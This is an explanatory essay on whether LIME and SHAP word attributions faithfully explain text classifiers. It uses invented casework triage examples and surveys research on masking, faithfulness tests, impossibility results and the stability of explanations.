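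SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* shows how the choice of filler can change a word's score. It uses a transformer that grades film reviews, and measures the output in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the quantity z in the formula for logistic regression. "I like this movie." scores 5.16, a probability above 0.99. Replacing "like this" with mask tokens lowers the score to 0.60, a probability of about 0.65. Replacing the same words with a single ellipsis lowers it only to 4.22, a probability of nearly 0.99. The two hidden words are therefore worth 4.56 with mask tokens and 0.94 with the ellipsis. Both figures are correct, and they differ apparently because the classifier treats "I … movie." as a favourable remark, while its prediction for the sentence with two masks is uncertain.

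The baseline depends on the filler too. In this software, it is the classifier's score for a text with every word masked, not for an average or neutral letter, as a caseworker might suppose. In an example from SHAP's *text plot*, another page of the documentation, three reviews given to the same classifier have baselines of about 0.10, 0.33 and 0.10 when converted to probabilities. Since the masked reviews contain no words, the difference most likely comes from their length. A classifier trained on complete letters has probably never been given a page of masks, so there is no reason to expect its score for one to be meaningful.

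For a linear model, the package can instead use an average as the baseline. A SHAP tutorial on logistic regression gives a word's attribution as its weight times the difference between its value in the document and its average value. Words that are not in the document therefore also receive attributions. Suppose that "thank you" has a weight of −1 in a classifier like DWP's journal tool, and that 60% of messages contain it. A message without it gets −1 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.6 for the missing phrase. This makes sense, since a message without thanks is a little more likely than average to be urgent. But a display that only marks words in the text would leave out the 0.6, so its marks would not add up to the score.

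### Probabilities or log-odds

The office also has to choose the unit in which SHAP divides the score. The invented journal message with "nowhere to sleep" and "can't cope" had weights of 2.5 and 2 and a constant of −5. If the two phrases are the players, these are their attributions in each unit:

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.01 | −5 |
| "nowhere to sleep" | 0.20 | 2.5 |
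| "can't cope" | 0.17 | 2 |
| Score | 0.38 | −0.5 |

When the score is in log-odds, SHAP returns the model's own weights. The joint effect that made deletions so hard to interpret disappears, because it came from the S-shaped curve that turns z into a probability. SHAP's tutorial therefore recommends log-odds, in which attributions add up more naturally.

With a transformer, the choice of unit can change which words rank highest. The tutorial explains the same lukewarm review of a science-fiction series in both probabilities and log-odds. In probabilities, the strongest evidence against a positive label is "who", followed by "there". In log-odds, it is "characters cannot be overcome with", followed by "cheap cardboard sets". Most people would find the second list more sensible, though that doesn't make it more faithful to the model. A reviewer's screen would normally show probabilities, because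 the threshold is a probability and few caseworkers know what a log-odds of 2.5 means. An office could calculate in log-odds and show only the order and colour of the words, but these would no longer explain the probability shown beside them.

### When every word is needed, or any one is enough

Two more invented classifiers show what a reader can miss in these numbers. The first gives a message a score of 1 if it contains "nowhere", "to" and "sleep", and 0 otherwise. The score rises from 0 to 1 when the last of the three words is added. Each word is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. A linear fit that weights all eight versions of the message equally gives each word only 1/4, because adding a word changes the score in one of the four combinations of the other two. The fitted surrogate then predicts 0.5 for a message that scores 1.

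The other classifier gives a score of 1 if the message contains "eviction" or "homeless". In a message with both words, whichever is added first raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing. SHAP averages over both orders, so each word gets 1/2, but the score would still be 1 if the writer had left out only one of them.

The table compares the attributions with the result of removing a word. Its third row uses the variant of the toy message from the discussion of LIME's bandwidth, with scores of 0.40, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.70.

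| What the classifier responds to | Word | Shapley value | Change in score if only this word goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" with "safe" | "not" | 0.425 | −0.75 |
| "not" with "safe" | "safe" | 0.275 | −0.60 |
| the same pair, variant scores | "safe" | −0.025 | −0.30 |
| all of three words | each of the three | 0.333 | −1 |
| either of two words | each of the two | 0.5 | 0 |

The last two columns have no stable relation. A word with an attribution of a third decides the outcome, while one with an attribution of a half makes no difference to it. In the variant, "safe" has a value close to zero because its opposite effects with and without "not" almost cancel out. The word strongly affects the classifier's score, but a caseworker would see no mark on it. SHAP at least gives a single value here, whereas the sign of LIME's coefficient depended on the bandwidth.

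Redundancy is probably the more common problem in real letters, because people in trouble tend to describe it in several ways. If a letter contains ten words that would each be enough for a flag, SHAP gives each word an attribution of 0.1. If a letter contains only one such word, that word gets the full 1. A display that marks only words above, say, 0.15 would mark nothing in the first letter, although its flag is much harder to remove than the second letter's.

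A reviewer therefore cannot tell from an attribution what would have changed the outcome. To find out whether a flag depends on a particular phrase, the reviewer has to remove the phrase and run the classifier again. This takes one extra run, far fewer than either explanation method needs, and a display could include a button for it.

### Kernel SHAP

A message of 30 words has 2³⁰ possible coalitions, or about a billion, so software cannot score them all. Lundberg and Lee's solution, Kernel SHAP, is a regression like LIME's. They showed that the regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty, measures squared errors and gives a copy with s of its M words visible this weight:

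weight = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of different copies with s visible words. The weights are very unlike LIME's, as they show for a message of five distinct words:

| Words visible | Weight in Kernel SHAP | Weight in LIME (default bandwidth) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 5 | infinite | 1 |

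Unlike LIME's weights, Kernel SHAP's are symmetric, so a copy with one visible word counts as much as a copy with one missing word. The first shows what a word does alone, and the second shows what a word does when all the others are present. Because the weights don't depend on how closely a copy resembles the original, SHAP is "local" only in the sense that it explains one document.

The infinite weights force the regression to match the baseline and the full score exactly, and the software builds them in as constraints. For the toy message, the constant must be 0.10 and the two attributions must add up to 0.70. What remains is to choose the attribution of "not", x, so that the errors for the two one-word copies are as small as possible:

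(0.10 − x)² + (−0.05 − (0.70 − x))²

The second term equals (x − 0.75)², so the best x is 0.425, the midpoint of 0.10 and 0.75, which is the same as the Shapley value.

Matching the scores of the copies with both words and with neither word exactly makes SHAP's sum less accurate for the copies with one word. It predicts 0.525 for the copy with only "not", which scores 0.20, and 0.375 for the copy with only "safe", which scores 0.05. Both predictions are 0.325 too high. The equally weighted linear fit missed all four scores, each by half that amount.

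For longer messages, Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of the coalitions and fits the regression to that sample. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the classifier than older sampling methods for similar accuracy. The result estimates the Shapley values, so the theorem applies to it only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

### What the SHAP package does with text by default

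When explaining a text classifier, the SHAP package's general interface automatically selects a method, which is not normally Kernel SHAP. In SHAP's current tutorial, it selects the partition explainer. This method doesn't treat all words alike, because it arranges the tokens in a hierarchy. Neighbouring tokens form small groups, small groups form larger ones, and two large groups make up the whole text.

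An older public copy of SHAP's *_partition.py* shows the procedure. The software starts with the two largest groups and treats them as two players. It measures how much each group changes the score when the other is masked and when the other is visible, then averages the two effects. It then splits each group into its two parts and repeats the calculation, both with the rest of the text masked and with it visible. It gives priority to the groups that change the score most, and stops when it reaches single tokens or its limit on classifier runs.

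The results are called Owen values in the documentation of SHAP's partition explainer. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* adds that values from a nested hierarchy like this one are called recursive Owen values or Winter values. They add up to the score, as ordinary Shapley values do, but the two can differ. They are equal if the model is linear or if only two words interact, so "not" and "safe" keep their 0.425 and 0.275 however the software groups the message.

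With three or more words, the scores depend on how the hierarchy groups them. Take the classifier that needs "nowhere", "to" and "sleep", and suppose that the hierarchy joins "nowhere" and "to" first. The pair and "sleep" are both indispensable, so each gets 1/2, and "nowhere" and "to" each get half of the pair's share, or 1/4. If the hierarchy had joined "to" and "sleep" first, "nowhere" would have received 1/2. The classifier needs all three words equally, but a caseworker who saw "sleep" marked twice as strongly as "nowhere" would naturally think that the classifier relied more on "sleep".

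The hierarchy saves time. If it is balanced, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each added token, so 30 tokens take hundreds of runs rather than a billion. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, put SHAP's default at 500 runs per explanation, a tenth of LIME's. That is enough to divide a text of roughly two dozen tokens completely, but most letters are far longer.

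When the budget runs out, SHAP leaves the remaining groups undivided and gives each a single number. In an example on SHAP's text plot page, a passage of 82 tokens from one review has a single attribution of 1.31. The passage describes struggling schools and a student who tries to burn one down, and the display doesn't show which part affected the classifier's score. If a later step needs a number for every token, as a chart of the most important words does, the software divides the group's number equally. Each of the 82 tokens then gets 0.016, and any strong word among them disappears from the chart.

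Groups can also help the reader, because the plot automatically merges small groups of tokens that have a strong joint effect. It may show "nowhere to sleep" as one phrase with one number, which is much closer to how DWP's phrase search works than three separate marks, one of them on "to". An older documentation page, SHAP's *Partition explainer*, defends leaving credit on groups because it makes sense to credit a continuous stretch in text, unlike in a table. The phrase has to be continuous, though. "Not" and "safe" are separated by "feel", and in a longer sentence they could end up in different groups, each with its own mark.

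### LIME and SHAP on the same letter

The two packages differ in almost every setting that affects what a caseworker sees. These are their defaults for text:

| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a number | each distinct word | each token or group of neighbouring tokens |
| A word that occurs twice | one number for both places | a number for each place |
| How words disappear | deletion | a mask token or an ellipsis |
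| What sets the influence of each copy | similarity to the original | the hierarchy of groups |
| Sum of the numbers | may miss the score | equals the score minus the baseline |
| Words shown | the ten largest | the whole text |
| Runs of the classifier | 5,000 | about 500 |

SHAP scores each occurrence of a repeated word separately, while LIME gives them all a single number. In one review in the sentiment tutorial, "but" occurs twice. The first has an attribution of −1.74 in log-odds, the most negative in the review, and the second has +0.10. A single number could not represent both well.

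SHAP replaces LIME's bandwidth with two other settings that an outsider cannot easily judge, the hierarchy and the mask. This is some progress, because the effect of a mask is easier to discuss than that of a bandwidth. An official can read a masked sentence and say whether it fairly represents a letter that doesn't mention eviction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and want anyone who reports attributions to state the assumptions behind them. An office using SHAP on text would have to record at least the mask, the unit, the grouping and the number of runs.

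The few direct comparisons on documents like those in casework slightly favour SHAP. Rawal and colleagues explained a language model's predictions of the outcomes of judicial appeals and compared the attributions with passages that annotators had marked as important. The area under the curve was 0.74 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME, both at their default settings, and 0.47 for random attributions. Their own method, which learns from the classifier's existing outputs and needs no perturbed documents, reached 0.77. These figures measure plausibility, since the annotators marked what mattered in the judgment without knowing what the model responded to.

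The same researchers list assumptions that LIME and SHAP share. One is that the classifier reacts to altered documents as it does to real ones, which is less plausible when the document is a page of masks. Another is that its output varies continuously and usually changes when a few words do. In future, many public bodies will sort letters by asking a large language model for a label, and the model may return only "urgent" or "not urgent". Every copy then scores 1 or 0, as in the examples with three necessary words and two sufficient ones. If a long letter gives several good reasons for the label, hiding any one of them doesn't change the score, so the explanation depends entirely on copies that are missing most of the letter.

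## Whether the marked words are the ones the classifier used

Rawal and colleagues measured how well SHAP explanations agree with annotators. Such agreement shows that an explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks sensible to a person, but not that it is faithful to the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge relies on a false account of the model, which they suggest may be the worst case.

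### A faithful explanation can look absurd

Suppose an office trains a classifier on letters it has received. Most of the urgent ones came from people who wrote hurriedly in clipped phrases such as "no food since Tuesday", and most of the routine ones came from advisers who write in full sentences. The classifier could learn to treat "the" and "of" as signs of a routine letter. When it scores an adviser's letter as not urgent, a faithful explanation may mark only those two words.

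The absurd explanation is accurate, and it is more useful than one that marked "tenancy" and "query", because it shows that the classifier is likely to miss an adviser's letter about a client in danger. But a caseworker who saw it would probably think that the explanation software had broken, and the wrong explanation would look far better.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should rely on human judgement. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the classifier well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing the marked words with words that people chose as evidence is not a valid test either, because an explanation has to account for the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

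They also reject better decisions by users as evidence that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking marks and would make better decisions, although the marks had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A display can therefore be helpful to caseworkers or faithful to the model without being both.

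An explanation that gives one number per word cannot be faithful to a large model in every respect. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose assessing instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For a public body, that means assessing the method on its own classifier and the mail it receives.

### Deleting the marked words

Most tests of faithfulness use deletion. If the marked words really produced the score, removing them should lower it, and a document reduced to those words should keep it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Where f is the classifier's score for the label it chose, x is the document and r is the set of marked words, the measures are:

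comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the marked words are sufficient.

In the message "I do not feel safe", only "not" and "safe" affect the score, which is 0.80 for the full message. This example shows why both are needed.

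| Words marked | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "safe" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "feel", "safe" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| "do", "feel" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The explanation in the second row marks one word that matters and one that doesn't, yet its comprehensiveness is nearly as good as the correct explanation's, because removing "safe" is enough to break the pair. Only its sufficiency reveals the error. The measures fail in the opposite way with a classifier that needs either "eviction" or "homeless". If a letter contains both words, an explanation that marks only "eviction" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because "homeless" keeps the score up when "eviction" is removed.

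Both measures depend on how many words count as marked, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. A deletion curve records the score as words are removed one at a time, starting with the highest attribution. A small area under the curve is better, because it means the score drops early. For the toy message, removing "not" and "safe" first gives an area of 0.16, and removing them last gives 0.61. An insertion curve records the score as words are added to an empty document in the same order, so a large area is better.

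On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which some researchers had used as explanations. Attention weights matched the words people had marked more closely, scoring 0.417 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random attributions. LIME was more faithful as measured by comprehensiveness, which is how much the probability of the predicted class falls when the highlighted words are deleted. It scored 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random attributions. An office that chose between the two by asking staff which highlighted words looked right would have picked attention, the less faithful method by this measure.

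LIME's advantage over random marks nearly disappeared on the longest documents, medical articles averaging about 4,800 tokens. Its comprehensiveness was 0.006, compared with −0.001 for random marks. Length may not be the cause, since the researchers had to use an older and much weaker classifier for these texts. Still, the results give an office little reason to rely on LIME to explain a decision about a ten-page letter.

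### LIME and SHAP on recent transformers

Researchers still use these measures. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a 2026 paper on removing attention layers from language models, applies both measures to LIME and Kernel SHAP. The test closest to casework is in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), which examines decision models. These are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Several companies released such models in autumn 2026, and offices could easily use them to sort post.

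One of Delaunay's tasks was to sort emergency-department notes into immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases. A program wrote the notes. Each had one or two sentences with clinical warning signs, such as dangerously low blood pressure, and a third of the notes also had an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family. The table gives results for the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. "One word at a time" means deleting each word by itself and recording the change in score.

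| Method | Comprehensiveness | Area under deletion curve | Top words in warning-sign sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.152 | 50–52% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.453 | 0.122 | 48–49% |
| One word at a time | 0.433 | 0.197 | 55–56% |
| Random | 0.056 | 0.561 | about 33% |

All three methods are far better than chance at finding words whose removal lowers the score. The differences between them are small, and the simplest method needs only one run per word. The last column measures something closer to plausibility, because it is based on the assumption that the model used the sentences a clinician would use. That assumption is generous for a model that classified only 64% of the notes correctly, although Delaunay calculated the column from correct outputs only.

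Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, found a larger gap between LIME and SHAP. They tested both methods on restaurant reviews classified by RoBERTa, a widely used transformer. Deleting the top words lowered the score by an average of 0.53 for LIME and 0.32 for SHAP. SHAP took about 2 seconds per review and LIME about 39, so SHAP probably ran the classifier far fewer times, and the gap may reflect computing budgets more than the methods themselves.

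The results also varied widely between reviews. LIME averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which is about as large as it can be for numbers between 0 and 1. That is the pattern to expect if deleting the marked words removed nearly all of the score in roughly half the reviews and hardly changed it in the other half. A caseworker therefore can't tell from the average whether the words LIME marked in a particular letter are the ones the classifier used.

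On longer film reviews with another transformer, DistilBERT, deleting the words LIME marked lowered the score by only 0.019, although they made up 29% of the average review. Either LIME marked the wrong words, or the reviews contained so many signs of the same opinion that deleting any selection of that size would have made little difference. The change in score does not show which explanation is correct.

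### The trouble with broken text

In Delaunay's triage test, sufficiency was below zero for both LIME and Kernel SHAP, meaning that the few top words alone got a higher score than the complete note. Delaunay suggests that the neutral sentences in a full note lower the model's certainty. The score for a handful of disconnected words like "seizing 68/40 clammy" may also mean very little, because nobody writes notes like that.

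The main objection to LIME, SHAP and the tests above is that they all rely on the classifier's scores for texts with missing words, which are unlike anything in its training data. If those scores are unreliable, so is any explanation built on them. A deletion test can't detect the problem because it relies on the same kind of text, and it may give a high score to an explanation that reflects the classifier's odd reactions to such text.

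Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for one trained classifier, the cause of a drop in score is clear, because removing the words changed the score. This is their reply to the usual objection that nobody can tell whether the score fell because information was lost or because the text became strange. Their own objection is to what people take the explanation to mean. Someone who reads that a word was important expects to learn how the classifier came to treat that word as evidence. But for inputs outside the training data, the score depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started.

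One example is a classifier trained on single words from a dictionary of positive and negative terms. To explain its score for "awful", the software replaces the word with a mask token and records the change in score. The mask token was not in the training data for this task, so the classifier's score for it is nearly arbitrary, and every explanation subtracts that score. Two offices could train the same model on the same dictionary, get the same label for "awful" and still get different attributions.

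Hase and colleagues removed random words from two datasets in five ways to test how much the method of removal matters, measuring how often transformers still chose the right label. The two methods that reduced accuracy the least were replacing words with mask tokens and making the model ignore their positions. Deleting the words reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the best method did.

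Delaunay found the opposite. Replacing random words in the triage notes with "[MASK]" lowered the score by 0.111 on average, while deleting them lowered it by only 0.056. The words were random in both cases, so lost information can hardly explain the larger drop. The two studies probably disagree because the transformers in the earlier one were trained partly by filling in masks, while Delaunay's models were not and treat "[MASK]" as a foreign string. An office therefore can't adopt a removal method from the literature without checking it on its own classifier. A reasonable check would be to remove random words from a few hundred letters with each method and keep the method that changes the scores least.

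A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every document with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on complete documents by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on incomplete ones by up to 22.9 points. LIME's measured faithfulness also fell, with comprehensiveness dropping from 33.9 to 22.1 points on a fact-checking dataset and from 52.0 to 36.3 on a set of yes/no questions. Some of this fall may be genuine, because a model trained on incomplete texts depends less on any one word. But Hase and colleagues attributed much of it to the original models' erratic behaviour on incomplete texts, which had made it easy to find deletions that moved the score to 0 or 1.

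Random search gives a further reason to doubt the words LIME marks. A search that tried random sets of words and kept the best-scoring set, using the same number of classifier runs as LIME, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. An office that has bought its classifier usually can't retrain it, so most public bodies would have to ask the supplier to do so.

### Planting the answer

A test can avoid deleting words if its designers know in advance which words the classifier uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens into some training documents and set the label according to the token. They then checked that the classifier had learned to use the tokens. Models trained with the tokens labelled at least 99.7% of the new test documents correctly, while models trained without them got 50%, the rate expected by chance. The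 first group must therefore have relied on the tokens, so a faithful explanation has to rank them at the top.

Bastings and colleagues report that some popular configurations did poorly even on these simple cues. The test has a definite right answer only for the planted words, and an explanation method that finds a made-up token may still miss a subtle cue in ordinary prose.

Delaunay planted rules in the model's instructions instead. A rule might tell the model to treat a routine note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". As in the "eviction" or "homeless" example, either word is enough. In such a case, removing one of the two words might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a drop of more than a third, while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Kernel SHAP recovered the interaction between the code words in 57 to 82% of cases when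 it used probabilities and in 89 to 100% when it used log-odds. Because the planted rules were known, this is evidence that log-odds can give a more faithful explanation when a letter contains several sufficient reasons.

### Filling the gaps with fluent words

Another reply to the objection is to replace words instead of deleting them, so that the text stays readable. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's surrogate model but uses a large language model to rewrite the document. Software chooses which words to keep, and the language model must copy those words exactly and fill each gap so that the sentence reads naturally. The method uses only 20 rewritten versions per document, while LIME uses 5,000 versions with words deleted.

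The language model is told to fill the gaps in half of the versions so as to preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half so as to push it towards a different one. For the second half, the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when the method needs "great". The method then fits the surrogate to the classifier's scores, as LIME does, and weights each version by its closeness in meaning to the original text as well as by the number of words they share.

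Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They measured how well each method ranked the words that human annotators had marked, on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5:

| | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

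LIME-LLM ranks first on all three. The researchers describe these figures as explanation fidelity, but they measure agreement with annotators, which is plausibility. If a classifier relied on "the" and "of", a faithful method would score badly in this table for marking those words.

LIME's score of 0.255 is also peculiar. It is much worse than chance, and reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, higher than anything else in the table. Something systematic must explain this, perhaps the treatment of positive and negative attributions. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, although the software's default for text is 25, so the LIME they tested may not be the one an office would install.

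The method's lasting weakness is that its explanations depend partly on the rewriting model's choices. For example, the language model may have to fill the gap left by removing "not" from "I do not feel safe". If it has to preserve the urgent label, it may write "I do rarely feel safe", and the score stays high, which makes "not" look unimportant. If it has to change the label, it may write "I do always feel safe", and the score drops sharply. Both sentences are readable, but the importance attributed to "not" depends on which replacement the language model generates. The software also tends to replace words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, so an assumption about which words matter is built into the explanation before the classifier has scored anything.

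Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model lowered the score from 0.681 to 0.578 on film reviews and from 0.627 to 0.550 on hate speech, with the same classifier and texts. Earlier attempts with weaker language models did worse still. Hase and colleagues found that averaging over a model's suggested replacements regularly lowered accuracy by more than 10 points compared with the best simple method. Lopardo and colleagues found that BERT, an older transformer, often produced sentences that were still meaningless, and took ten times as much computation as masks. Language models have improved greatly since, so the fluency problem has probably gone, but better fluency doesn't settle whether to replace a word with "rarely" or "always".

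In casework, the office would have to send claimants' letters through a second model, which may belong to another company and may refuse to process them. A rival method that asks a language model for free paraphrases produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech texts, which Mihaila and colleagues attribute to safety filters. Letters about abuse or suicide could well trigger the same filters, and reviewers most need explanations for these letters.

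### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even with perfectly natural replacements, a list of attributions leaves things out. The invented scores below belong to two classifiers that give "I do not feel safe" the same SHAP explanation:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with "not" only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Score with "safe" only | 0.10 | 0.50 |
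| Score with both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP value of "not" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP value of "safe" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a reviewer wants to know whether the flag depends on "safe". Deleting the word lowers the first classifier's score to 0.40, which removes the flag, but leaves the second classifier's score at 0.80. The SHAP values are identical for both, so the reviewer cannot tell from them which classifier is in use.

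Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the baseline, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the best-known gradient-based method, have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

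The user in the theorem wants to know how the model behaves when one input changes a little and the others stay the same, for instance whether the output rises, falls or doesn't react. The input must be able to take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline must include values outside that range. The class of possible models must also include models that combine any behaviour near the present value with simple bent lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

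Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. SHAP can assign an attribution of 0, 1 or −5 to an input that the model ignores near its present value. This is because SHAP also counts the model's behaviour far from that value, near the baseline, and a model can have whatever behaviour there produces the given attribution.

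"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Take any rule for deciding from the attributions whether the model reacts to an input. The rule has some chance of detecting a reaction that exists (its sensitivity) and some chance of correctly reporting that there is none (its specificity). The theorem takes the worst model in the class for each of these and shows that:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

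Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1. So no rule that has to work for every model in the class can guarantee more than a coin toss does. The theorem does not imply that SHAP values are random, or that a rule based on them fails for most models.

This theorem is about what a user can't learn from any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

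Once the user has settled on a question, running the model directly can answer it. Deleting "safe" and scoring the message once is enough to separate the two classifiers in the table. For inputs with a continuous range, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough. If n is the number of randomly chosen test values, δ the size of the range, ε the smallest change in output that matters, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change, their test never reports a reaction that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability of at least:

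1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs may change together. For ten inputs, a probability above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs. A reviewer who suspects one phrase can therefore check it with a few direct queries, but finding out which of all possible combinations matter takes far more.

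### From the worst case to one classifier

The theorem barely applies to DWP's journal tool, because the tool is a logistic regression and SHAP, computed in log-odds, returns its weights as long as the phrases don't overlap.

A transformer like the one DWP uses on its post is rich enough for the theorem, but the theorem doesn't apply directly because its proof needs inputs that take a range of values, and a word in a letter is either there or not. The two invented classifiers show that words still leave some ambiguity. It is milder because scores between 0 and 1 limit how much a classifier's behaviour on distant inputs can cancel its behaviour on nearby ones.

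SHAP also suits the question reviewers ask about text better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images, and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all of these experiments. But they were asking about small changes near the present value, while SHAP measured the difference from a distant baseline. With text, a reviewer usually asks what happens when a word is removed, and SHAP averages the effects of such removals. This is probably why Kernel SHAP did so much better than random marks on Delaunay's triage notes. Nobody seems to have repeated Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on text, so this explanation remains a guess.

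Given the worst case, an office has no guarantee that the marked words are the ones its classifier used, so it has to test this on its own classifier. This is easier with letters than with the short reviews used in most research, because removing a whole sentence usually leaves a letter that somebody could have written. An office could take 200 flagged letters, remove the sentence with the highest total attribution from each, and count how many flags disappear. It would then repeat the test on the original letters, this time removing a random sentence of similar length. If removing the marked sentences clears 120 flags and removing the random ones clears 15, the marks are identifying text the classifier relies on. If the counts are 40 and 30, the office should not show staff the marks. Apart from producing the explanations, the test takes 400 runs of the classifier, fewer than SHAP's default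 for a single letter.

Even if LIME and SHAP mark the same words, that does not show that the classifier used them. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) compared several attribution methods on the internal features of a small language model. The methods agreed strongly with one another but poorly with the effects Xie measured by switching features off. Xie studied internal features rather than words, but methods that share an assumption can share the errors it causes in either setting.

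The count also has to be repeated whenever the supplier retrains the model. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), researchers retrained a classifier of legal documents to make it fairer. Its performance stayed about the same, but the sufficiency of the SHAP explanations for the top 5% of words worsened from 0.128 to 0.170, with a decline in all five training runs. An office that watched only the error rates would not have noticed that its explanations had become less faithful.

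## Whether the explanation stays the same

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone runs it again or alters its settings. It matters in administration because two people may explain the same output months apart. Suppose a caseworker opens a flagged letter in March and sees "eviction" and "Friday" marked. In September a tribunal asks the department to run the explanation again, and the software marks "eviction" and "children". The claimant could reasonably suspect the department of changing its reasons, even though the letter, the classifier and the score have not changed.

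Random sampling may be the cause, because LIME draws new perturbed documents on every run. The department may also have used different settings in September, perhaps unknowingly if a software update changed a default. Or it may have used LIME the first time and SHAP the second. Using more perturbed documents reduces the effect of chance, and a record of the settings lets the tribunal reuse them. But rerunning the software can't reconcile LIME with SHAP, because they measure different things. *Which LIME should I trust?* points out that people who receive an unstable explanation cannot tell where the instability comes from, so they may lose confidence in the classifier too.

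### Chance

The obvious test is to run LIME several times on one document and compare the rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, defines consistency as the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(a, b)

R is the number of runs, and ρ(a, b) is Spearman's rank correlation between runs a and b, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ten runs give 45 pairs. On a long letter, the consistency figure can be too low because it includes every word. If 200 unimportant words change ranks at random, consistency falls even though the caseworker sees the same marks each time.

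Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a simple classifier to tell posts in an electronics newsgroup from posts in a cryptography newsgroup, and it was right 92% of the time. They then ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts and counted how often each word appeared in the top three. For one post, every run gave "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For the other, the words were uninformative, and only "information" seemed related to the topic.

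Zhang and colleagues treat this contrast between documents as a form of uncertainty, but it does not show whether an explanation changes from run to run. LIME can return uninformative words on every run, and those words may accurately reflect a classifier that had little evidence to use. Words that appear on every run can also be poor reasons for a classification. "Sternlight" looks like a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so the classifier may have recognised the writer instead of the subject.

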